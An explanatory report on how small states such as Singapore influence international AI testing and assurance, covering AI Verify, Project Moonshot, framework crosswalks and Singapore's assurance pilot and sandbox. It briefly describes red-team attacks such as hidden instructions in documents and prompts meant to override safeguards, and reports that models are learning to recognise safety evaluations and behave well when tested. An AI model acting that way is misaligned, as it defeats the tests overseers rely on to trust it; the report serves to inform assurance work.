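# How small, technologically advanced states influence international AI testing and assurance

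## What AI assurance is and what small states bring to it

AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, through tests, audits and documents that other people can examine. Companies do much of this work on their own products. Governments, standards bodies and specialist testing firms also take part, and they supply many of the methods.

Most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) come from companies in the United States and China. Singapore, Switzerland, Israel and the Nordic countries have none of the leading laboratories, yet they write testing toolkits, sit on standards committees, host summits and propose international rules. A developer in California or Beijing has no obvious reason to take notice, because these governments cannot license or tax it and each offers only a small market.

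### From a test to a certificate

Take a hospital that wants a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. A supplier has built one on a general-purpose model from an American developer, adding the hospital's leaflets and a set of instructions.

An evaluation is a structured test of what the chatbot does. Doctors might write 500 typical questions, agree on acceptable answers, run the chatbot and count its mistakes. The result is of little use until someone sets a passing standard, such as requiring the chatbot to send every patient who describes a stroke to the emergency department. Governments often leave out this standard. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including Singapore, Switzerland and Israel.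 Most provisions on testing named a kind of test but gave no threshold, benchmark or failure condition.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail. A red team would try to get the chatbot to suggest a lethal dose or reveal another patient's records, or would hide instructions in a document that the chatbot reads. One success proves that a failure is possible, but a week without one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the next attacker may be more inventive or have more time.

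An audit checks a claim against the evidence for it. If the supplier claims that the chatbot treats all patients alike, an auditor would ask for test records and logs, and might run new tests. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), a British government unit, described a bias audit as submitting inputs and observing outputs, as in experiments that compare two résumés, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding name. The hospital's auditor could describe the same chest pain to the chatbot under two such names and compare the advice.

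Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Firms may also withhold what outside auditors need because they worry about commercial secrets or the security of their systems, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

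Two honest auditors can disagree about the same chatbot if they measure bias differently. Technical standards are meant to prevent this. They are documents, agreed in a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that set out requirements or methods. For example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) uses ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently in its audits of algorithms. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, so the hospital could bind its supplier to one by writing it into the purchase agreement.

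An outside body can issue a certificate if a product or its supplier satisfies a standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". ISO does not issue certificates. Buyers need to check what a certificate covers. In *What is AI assurance in practice*, an article from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, BSI's Tim McGarr distinguished testing a product from certifying an organisation, and noted that BSI already certifies organisations against ISO 42001, a standard for management systems. The chatbot's supplier could hold that certificate and manage its processes well, but still ship a chatbot that gets doses wrong.

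Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing firm or certifier is competent and impartial. National bodies grant it, such as UKAS in Britain and the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC). This level suits a small state because countries can agree to accept one another's results, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* calls mutual recognition. Since 1 January 2026, one organisation, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, has managed the worldwide arrangements. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives their principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". SAC is a full member, so in the fields that the arrangements cover, a report from an accredited laboratory in Singapore has the same formal standing abroad as one from a far larger country.

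Most assurance practices are still new in AI. According to an independent report published by the UK government, assurance as a paid service began in accounting and later spread to fields such as cybersecurity. Those fields now have settled standards, repeatable audits and certification schemes. In September 2025 the British roadmap described the AI assurance market as too immature to benefit fully from accrediting firms or certifying their methods. One concern was that a certificate might suggest agreement on best practice where none exists. Another was that certification might be too slow. Certifying cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and an AI product can change several times in that period.

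### Models, applications and treaties

Assurance can cover training data, models, whole systems and the wider setting in which people use them, according to techUK (2024), a British trade association. For the hospital, the important distinction is between the American developer's model and the chatbot that the supplier built on it.

Testing the model shows what it can do across many uses, including ones the hospital would never think of. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong at this level. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires these capabilities in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. A patient chatbot's refusal to discuss pathogens doesn't show what a determined user could get from the underlying model elsewhere. The most direct test is a human uplift study, which measures what a model adds to what people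 could achieve without it. Only two provisions in the sample call for one, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the British AI Security Institute's approach to evaluations.

Application testing means testing the finished product, with its instructions, documents and filters in place. The model developer's own results cannot replace it. A practitioner in the ICAEW article called the performance evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, "very generic" but a useful first step before users measure performance in their own setting. The hospital and its supplier can give a tester access to the chatbot, while deep testing of the model, especially before release, needs the developer's permission. A state without a laboratory can therefore do a great deal of application testing without that permission.

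Both kinds of test share a weakness. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the expert-written *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use. A good score may therefore partly reflect a model behaving well because it is being tested.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "verification" to mean assessing whether a system works as specified, but in arms control the word means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A company selling a chatbot to a hospital submits it for testing because it wants the sale, whereas a government that has secretly trained a forbidden model has every reason to submit a different one. Even a flawless evaluation of a declared model cannot show whether an undeclared one is running in another data centre,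 so researchers are developing separate hardware and cryptographic methods to measure things like training compute.

### Which states, and how they differ

"Small" here refers to population and diplomatic weight. These countries are rich and have strong universities, and some have substantial computing power. Switzerland's Alps and Finland's LUMI are among the world's most powerful supercomputers (Pong Soon Wu, *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States*, a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore).

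Their legal positions differ more than their incomes. Denmark, Sweden and Finland belong to the European Union, so they had a vote on its AI Act and must apply it. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding duties in their sample that require a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the Act and the other in South Korea. Norway and Iceland belong to the European Economic Area, through which they adopt much of the EU's single-market law without voting on it. Switzerland belongs to neither. Schwab and colleagues found nothing there on evaluating general-purpose AI, and their expert reviewer attributed the thin Swiss record to reliance on the EU Act's effect outside the Union.

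Singapore has no such bloc to legislate for it. It hosts large American and Chinese technology firms and tries to keep both, a policy international relations scholars call hedging. Israel is a close security and technology partner of the United States, which helps it get access to American firms but would probably hurt its standing with the Chinese government.

Israel is also a borderline case of a state with "no frontier laboratory". Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026 and on published estimates, trained a general-purpose model at the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations set in a Californian law. Israel meets this definition, but it hosts part of Safe Superintelligence, a US-headquartered company with frontier ambitions co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The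 company calls itself "an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv". Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* reported that it was recruiting dozens of people for the Tel Aviv office. By late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and had over 50 employees across the two cities, and one investor expected its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

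### Routes to influence

The simplest way for a small state to influence AI testing is to publish a tool that others adopt. A good test takes specialists and months of work to build, so a government that gives one away saves others that work. Singapore has gone furthest in this. Schwab and colleagues describe Singapore's AI Verify framework as one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks. The framework is voluntary, so its spread depends on whether testers find it useful.

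Drafting standards is slower but can have a wider effect. Each participating country in an ISO committee has one vote, regardless of size, and experts who bring a worked-out text have an advantage over those who bring only opinions. Once the committee adopts the text, a legislature or large buyer on another continent may refer to it and make it binding there.

A state can also gain influence by convening meetings. The host has a say in the guest list and the agenda, and often writes the first draft of what the meeting produces. The Singapore Consensus came out of this kind of convening, as did the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore launched with Rwanda.

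Last, a small state can supply expertise that rival states trust. Pong writes that small states are gaining ground as "honest brokers" in AI governance. The claim is plausible, though it comes from an institute in one of the states concerned. The main reason for caution, which Pong also raises, is that small states depend on larger ones for security, markets and technology, and this exposes them to pressure. He cites Lithuania's dispute with China in 2022 and the cyberattack on Estonia in 2007. If a government gives way to one side, its testers lose the trust of the other.

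Analysts disagree about how much small states can achieve. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, argues that the AI governance community has misread what states without a frontier developer can realistically do, and that governing how people deploy models is more tractable for them. Schwab and colleagues accept that such states, acting alone, cannot write treaties that bind the laboratories, but think they can build the operational machinery around international agreements. The two positions hardly conflict on application testing. They disagree about frontier models, where a small state needs either a developer's consent or a larger ally.

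### Signs that influence is real

If a state has influenced AI testing, someone outside its government should be doing something differently. Four signs are open to observation.

| Sign | What to look for | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Others use the tool | Foreign firms or agencies publish results obtained with it | Downloads and pilot projects may lead to no regular use |
| Its text enters a standard or law | Matching wording, or a reference by name | Drafters often borrow without naming the source, so a count of references is too low |
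| Developers grant access | Testers receive a model, ideally before release | Access may be shallow or last only a few days |
| Behaviour changes | A developer fixes a fault or delays a release; a hospital refuses to buy | Firms seldom explain why, and might have acted anyway |

A change in behaviour is the strongest of these and the hardest to trace to one cause. A government's announcement of access deserves scrutiny, because research cited by Schwab and colleagues found that, according to independent evaluators, developers grant access inconsistently and for days rather than weeks.

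Signatures and launch events are much weaker evidence. A government gives up little by signing a declaration on frontier models when no company on its territory trains them. A launch shows only that a tool exists on that day. Yet rankings tend to measure whether something exists, since that is easiest to count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a country index, includes among its criteria whether an AI certification or testing scheme exists and whether the country has published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024, and a country can meet both without any developer changing a model.

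Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law, and none of the national safety or evaluation institutes in the sample, including Singapore's and Switzerland's, has enforcement powers. The number of documents a country has is also a poor guide to their legal force. Schwab and colleagues count thirteen relevant instruments in Singapore and three in Israel. But Singapore's framework for generative AI only recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness, and it doesn't define that level, while Israeli guidance on money laundering ties its expectations to a reporting system that already operates by law.

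Voluntary documents can still influence behaviour. Japan also has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues in an interview that recipients of ministry guidance there take it to mean "obey". The expert said compliance comes through sourcing, bidding and procurement, not enforcement. The researchers could not have learned this from the text of the guidance.

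## AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, and its spread

AI Verify, built by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is a questionnaire and a set of free software tests that companies can use to examine their own AI systems and produce reports for customers, auditors or regulators. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) describes the agency as an economic developer, a regulator and a "social leveller", so the agency that built the tests is also responsible for promoting digital business.

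### From advice to a toolkit

IMDA released its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, the framework advises companies on who inside the company answers for its AI, how far humans should take part in decisions, how to manage data and models, and how to deal with customers and others affected. It comes with a self-assessment guide and two volumes of case studies from organisations such as HSBC and Visa. A company that follows all this advice may still have little evidence to show a sceptical buyer.

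On 25 May 2022 IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched an early version of AI Verify for companies to try. They had consulted Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines, among others. In June 2023 IMDA published the code for anyone to use or change. It also set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops the toolkit with outside contributors.

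The early toolkit could not test generative AI, which produces text or images. Singapore issued a separate governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and updated the AI Verify questionnaire to cover it in May 2025. The newest framework covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. Like the 2019 text, the framework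 is guidance and not law.

### How an assessment runs

AI Verify has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. For each principle, IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out the outcomes to aim for, the steps that should lead to them, and the evidence that a company has taken those steps. The AI Verify Foundation's interactive online version has 106 checks, from one for explainability to 17 for safety.

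Most checks require documents. One transparency check is whether the company has designed a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy itself. The bank answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. A "yes" means the document exists, but the policy may be poor or staff may ignore it.

Software also tests the model for explainability, robustness and fairness. The bank loads the model file and test data into the toolkit, which runs on the bank's own systems. AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* describes this as black-box testing, meaning the software assesses the model's predictions without examining its inner workings.

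AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives results for a mock model of this kind. The explainability test used SHAP values to estimate how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the model's predictions. Eight inputs mattered, including gender and race. The accompanying advice is that the company consider sharing the list with stakeholders, or grouping the inputs into vaguer categories if the details are confidential. It doesn't flag the use of gender and race as a problem.

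The robustness test altered the data slightly and ran the model again. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report included a warning that the model may not be robust, but no comment on the original 50% accuracy, which random guessing would also achieve on these yes-or-no predictions.

The fairness test compared the model's errors for two genders. One of the company's two chosen measures was the false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given kind that turn out wrong. For the bank, this includes the share of people marked as likely defaulters who would have repaid. The rates for the two genders differed by 0.04 for one prediction and 0.01 for the other. If the company considers these gaps negligible, the report recommends no further action.

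The sample company also completed 85 process checks, answering "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. AI Verify has no pass mark, so the company did not fail. A "no" leads only to a note that the company should assess the possible risk.

IMDA states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or unbiased. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, IMDA left standards out because it hopes that testers around the world will use the open code to work out suitable ones for each industry. Industry-specific standards make some sense, since a gap of 0.04 between men and women may be trivial in a film recommender but serious in lending. But until an industry agrees on a threshold, two banks with very different results can both truthfully say that they have used AI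 Verify.

### Project Moonshot

The credit model gives one of two answers, which can later be checked against the outcome. A chatbot instead writes free text, and it can invent facts, insult a user or reveal personal data. In 2024, Singapore released a second open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, for such products. AI Verify offers a checklist and three technical tests for traditional models, while Moonshot offers benchmarks and automated red teaming for applications built on large language models (AI Verify Foundation, 2024).

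A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A chatbot's owner can run the same prompts on every version to see whether an update has made it better or worse. But a benchmark covers only what its writers thought of, and a developer who knows the prompts can prepare for them. Moonshot includes benchmarks for different countries and cultures, which is useful because a remark about religion that is harmless in one country may cause serious offence in another.

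Automated red teaming uses software to generate hostile prompts, rather than taking them from a fixed list, and to flag the ones that produce an unwanted answer. It can find failures that no benchmark covers, but the number it finds depends on how extensive the search is, so the results are harder to compare between products.

The 2025 AI Verify questionnaire brings the two toolkits together. It suggests using Moonshot to test whether a product invents facts, produces toxic text, harms particular groups, leaks personal information, or performs worse when inputs are reworded or contain typing errors. Here too, the company picks the benchmarks. Its own staff, such as the product manager and the risk team, then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

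### One check in three frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore has produced several for AI Verify, and some admirers draw broad conclusions from them. In a 2026 Asia Times opinion article, the angel investor Chris Chen wrote that a company using AI Verify gains credibility with Singaporean, American and European regulators "in a single audit pass". Following one check across the tables is a good way to test this claim.

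The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) lists check Safety 4.1.1 as an assessment of materiality, meaning how much an AI system could matter to the people it affects. A bank, for example, would write down the risks of its credit model, justify its choice of controls and give the document to those accountable for the system. The check has counterparts in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

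| Framework | Where the check sits | What that part of the framework covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify, 2023 numbering | Safety 4.1.1 | A written assessment of one system, given to those accountable for it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern 1, and six other categories | Under Govern 1, policies and practices for AI risk across the whole organisation, in place and working |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mainly A.5 | A process for assessing impacts, records of the results, and the effects on individuals, groups and society |

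The match is only approximate. The October 2023 crosswalk (NIST, 2023) lists the materiality check as one of 17 entries beside Govern 1. The bank's document would help show that the bank manages AI risk, but an assessment of one model cannot show that the bank's policies work throughout the organisation. The ISO table, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), matches three AI Verify entries to a group of four controls. An ISO auditor would want to see a standing process that also covers the bank's other AI systems.

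Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2025 edition of AI Verify gives the number 4.1.1 to a new check on benchmarks and red teaming and moves the materiality check to 4.2.1. A compliance officer who used the 2024 ISO table with the 2025 questionnaire would therefore pull the wrong evidence. The newer table for generative AI, from NIST (2025), uses the new numbers and matches the materiality check to three actions that NIST suggests. Both older tables refer to a twelfth section, on organisational considerations, whose checks the Future of Privacy Forum marked as "in development" in January 2024. The 2025 edition has only eleven sections.

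The 2023 crosswalk left out the technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them to. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company can still use the test results to support its work under the framework, for example by reporting a fairness measure that NIST mentions. The 2025 table includes checks that involve benchmarks and red teaming. It links them to actions that NIST recommends but doesn't specify what score would be good enough.

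Chen's claim is wrong for each of the three regulators. Singapore has no general AI law under which a regulator could approve the bank's model. NIST is a standards agency with no power to license a credit model. Its *Crosswalk Documents* states that listing a table does not imply endorsement or mean that one framework fully covers the other. IMDA describes AI Verify as "consistent with" European Union frameworks, which is vaguer than a clause-by-clause mapping to the AI Act. European authorities are still working out how to check compliance with the Act. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, identified the lack of a systematic way to verify the Act's requirements as a central problem in applying it.

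Legal recognition would require an authority to agree to accept results obtained elsewhere, as happens under mutual recognition arrangements for accredited laboratories. A crosswalk compares the questions in two frameworks but does not oblige anyone to accept the answers. The bank saves work because it can write one risk assessment and file it three times, but each recipient can still reject it.

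### Who has taken it up

Many companies have shown interest in AI Verify. According to IMDA, more than 50 joined or enquired about the 2022 pilot, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM. By early 2024 the AI Verify Foundation had over 60 general members and seven premier members: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. However, membership costs a large firm little, and IMDA does not report how many companies ran the tests or changed a product afterwards. The premier members also set the toolkit's direction, so firms that sell AI help decide how others test it.

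There is better evidence that organisations have used the older advice, the Model Framework. IMDA's case studies, which are success stories it selected itself, describe how named organisations applied the framework. One of them is a foreign public body, the city of Darwin in Australia.

The joint work with NIST shows that a large country's agency took AI Verify seriously enough to compare it line by line with its own framework, though NIST also lists comparison tables for Japanese and South Korean guidance. Much of the borrowing has run from the United States to Singapore, which has made its toolkit easier to accept abroad partly by rewriting it using other countries' terms. For example, one outcome in the 2025 AI Verify questionnaire, on scientific integrity and testing, repeats a passage of NIST's framework almost word for word, including the American abbreviation TEVV, for "test, evaluation,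 verification and validation".

Singapore's influence is clearer in Southeast Asia. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The guide's practical advice covers the same four areas as Singapore's Model Framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. An expanded guide for generative AI followed in 2025. Its nine topics, including accountability, data, incident reporting and third-party testing, match those in Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, also see Singapore's influence in the 2024 guide.

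ASEAN's AI guide is the closest Singapore has come to exporting a text that other governments have adopted as their own, though it is voluntary. ASEAN mainly took the structure of Singapore's management advice, and a company in Jakarta or Hanoi can follow the guide without running AI Verify.

### A playbook for 108 countries

Singapore has also offered its tools to the Forum of Small States, an informal grouping at the United Nations that it helped to found in 1992 and that now has 108 members. Singapore added a digital branch in 2022. Members reported that they lacked money, data and specialists, and that their markets were too small to give them much say in how others develop AI. They asked for examples of what had worked elsewhere. In response, IMDA and Rwanda's ministry for information technology compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States*, with contributions from 24 countries and two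 United Nations bodies, and published it in September 2024.

Most of the playbook is about using AI rather than testing it. Estonia describes training a tenth of its public employees each year, Mauritius describes using drones over cane fields, and Switzerland presents a network for sharing supercomputers. The chapter on trust advises governments to start with existing laws, such as those on personal data, and add guidelines where these fall short. It also recommends open-source testing tools, because testing can be too expensive for small businesses, and cites Singapore's AI Verify and Moonshot as examples, with an address for enquiries.

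Free software and a ready-made list of questions save time and money for a ministry with a handful of technical staff. But someone still has to choose suitable tests, prepare local data and interpret the scores, and the playbook provides neither money nor testers for this. IMDA runs one-week courses for officials, and more than 25 countries had taken part by the time of publication. None of the case studies from other countries mentions AI Verify. Rwanda's own example, a service that helps call-centre nurses identify urgent patients, used a governance framework from the World Economic Forum.

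### Who chooses the test

The most serious criticism of AI Verify is that a company can choose tests that make its system look good. The questionnaire lets the system's owner choose the fairness measure, and it lists ten for models that sort people into categories. The same model can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model assesses two groups of 100 loan applicants. In the first group 50 people would default, and in the second 20 would. The model marks 50 people in the first group as likely defaulters and is right about 40 of them. It marks 10 in the second group and is right about 8. The false discovery rate, the share of marked people who would have repaid, is 20% in both groups, so the model is fair by this measure. But among all the people who would have repaid, the model wrongly marks 10 of 50 (20%) in the first group and 2 of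 80 (2.5%) in the second. A reliable borrower in the first group is therefore eight times as likely to lose a loan, and a bank that reported only the false discovery rate would not have to disclose this difference.

The design does set some limits. A decision tree guides the choice of measure, and the report names the selected measure and gives the number of tests the company skipped. Only an unaltered report generated by the toolkit may carry the AI Verify name, so a company cannot delete a bad page and still use the name. It can, however, test privately and never publish the report.

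Manoj Harjani raises a more general doubt in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Harjani considers it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the riskier uses of AI, and argues that governance has paid too little attention to deliberate attacks on AI systems. A company that tests itself has little reason to look hard for weaknesses that only an attacker would find.

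At Davos in 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong defended Singapore's approach as flexible, saying that the country had an elaborate code of conduct for AI but regulated with a "very light touch" so that it could adapt as the technology changed. AI Verify also allows outside testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) offers it for "self or independent assessment", and the questionnaire lists external auditors among its intended users. IMDA has since added a sandbox that pairs companies with specialist testers, and starter kits that recommend particular tests.

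Testing methods are changing every few months, so it is reasonable to keep thresholds out of law for now. The need for flexibility is a weaker reason to let companies choose their own tests, since IMDA could require every lender to report the same three fairness measures without setting pass marks.

Voluntary rules may also carry more weight in Singapore than elsewhere. Allen and colleagues call the approach "quasi-regulation", in which the government steers businesses without formal rules but can quickly impose legal ones if it sees the need. A bank in Singapore therefore takes some risk if it ignores IMDA's advice. Allen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in larger countries with other institutions. Companies there may have no reason to expect a law to follow if they don't complete the questionnaire.

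## Singapore's assurance sandbox, tester accreditation and the ISO testing standard

AI Verify was built mainly for companies that test themselves. Since February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have also been building a market for outside testing. They watched specialist firms test real products, wrote guidance based on what they learned, began to accredit the firms, and proposed an international standard for such tests. The standard matters most for Singapore's influence abroad, because it could shape the work of testers who have never used a Singaporean toolkit.

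### Seventeen products and sixteen testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025. It paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI product. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the pilot's rules. Each product had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole product, not just the underlying model. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. They wanted to learn how deployers chose which risks to focus on, how testers designed tests for those risks, and where they ran into difficulty.

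The main finding was that risks depend on context. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about remarks that would offend Malaysian religious or racial sensitivities. CheckMate, which runs a scam checker, worried that fraudsters would trick it into calling their messages genuine. Standard benchmarks were little help with such problems, and only five of the 17 products were tested with them. Thirteen participants had trouble finding or making suitable test data.

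Context also affects the scoring. One common measure of a summary's completeness gives every point in the source equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if the rest is good. Another measure, "faithfulness", can require either that the source supports each statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A chatbot that invents a harmless-looking detail fails the first version but passes the second.

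For these reasons the testers needed human experts at every stage: to pick the risks, choose the measures, label the right answers, check the automated graders and interpret the scores. Most testers used a second language model as a grader because people cannot read thousands of answers. PwC's Leigh Bates warned in the report that such a grader may be biased if it runs on the same family of models as the product, though PwC had not seen this happen. AI Verify Foundation found that participants underestimated how much of the experts' time the testing would take.

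Deciding what to test used up much of the schedule, so the tests were small. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, while two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the exercise. A medium-sized company could manage that, but a few hundred cases can easily miss a rare failure.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built a tool to help doctors decide when a patient should have another colonoscopy. It reads the colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends a follow-up interval under American guidelines. The tool uses a fine-tuned version of Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the tool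 widely without a person checking every summary.

The hospital had been scoring the summaries with an off-the-shelf measure but wasn't sure the scores were reliable. Its partner in the pilot, the consulting firm SoftServe, designed a more detailed set of tests. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, and its experts wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for each.

Test A compared the tool's facts with the experts' facts, and Test B compared their recommendations. Test C checked the tool's facts for contradictions, such as a "largest adenoma" listed for a patient with no adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous). For Test D, SoftServe wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code and ran it on the facts the tool had extracted to check whether the tool's recommendation followed from them. Test E, which the team did not run during the pilot, would have checked the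 experts' answers for consistency.

The scores are confidential, but the partners published some lessons. Sometimes the tool gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, a fault that a tester who checked only the final recommendation would have missed. This can happen because different findings may lead to the same advice. Under the American guidelines, one large adenoma or five small ones can each call for a follow-up in three years, so a tool that misreads the size of the large one may still give the right date for a patient who has both. The same error could produce the wrong date for a patient who has only the large one.

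The team also found that extracting the facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, so the hospital could try that method. SoftServe's code did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch did not always mean that the tool was wrong.

The project took about 30 hours. The partners thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones, and suggested using 1,000 to estimate accuracy in practice.

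### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tool had handled 300 reports without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the reports are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximation of this limit.

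| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even with a perfect score on the hospital's 100 reports, the system could still have made errors for three in every hundred patients. That may be acceptable if a doctor reads each summary, but it is a poor basis for removing the doctor's review.

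The official guidance that followed the pilot, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. Samples of this size are good for finding common faults, but the table shows that they provide little information about rare ones.

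In the guidance, IMDA also wrongly states that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, repeating a figure from a guest article in the pilot report. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 300 different questions, because a product that handles one wording will probably handle most of the others.

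Most importantly, the result holds only for inputs like those in the test. Doctors at another hospital may use different abbreviations, and the tool could fail on their reports far more often. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* calls for tests that reflect how people use a system. Even if the tool fails on no more than 1% of ordinary questions, a determined attacker may succeed more often than that.

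### The sandbox and the starter kits

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. By May 2026, the two programmes had together tested 30 products from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The pilot tested 17 of these, which leaves 13 for the sandbox, including a hiring agent, a legal search engine and a chatbot that offers children emotional support.

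AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS took part in the pilot and returned for the sandbox, each with a different tester. Returning is better evidence that the testing is useful than joining for the first time, because returning participants already know how much staff time it takes. But participants also get publicity, so they may not be returning only to improve their products.

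Taking part in the sandbox does not lead to official approval. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that participants should not expect a certificate and that regulators may observe a project unless the participant chooses to exclude them. Participants must publish a case study of their methods and difficulties, but not their results. Other testers can learn from the methods, but without the results a patient or customer cannot find out whether the product did well or whether anyone fixed it afterwards.

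IMDA put the lessons into the Starter Kit. The consultation draft of May 2025 covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. More than 60 companies commented on the draft. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, also covered bias in decision-making.

Hallucination means false or invented output. To measure it in a long answer, a tester can split the answer into separate claims and check each one. Suppose a full answer about a shop's refund policy needs five facts, and a chatbot gives three of them plus one false claim. Its precision is 75%, because three of its four claims are correct, and its completeness is 60%, because it gives three of the five facts needed. A shop may care most about precision, since customers can ask another question, but a doctor who relies on a summary of a patient's history needs both.

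For undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text, the tester measures how often it appears and how much effort it takes a user to get it. The tester also counts refusals of harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Tests for data disclosure (now called "data leakage") work in much the same way, except that the tester tries to extract customer records or confidential instructions.

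Adversarial prompts are inputs meant to override a product's safeguards, either typed directly or hidden in a document. Testers can check for bias with paired comparisons, as in the résumé experiments.

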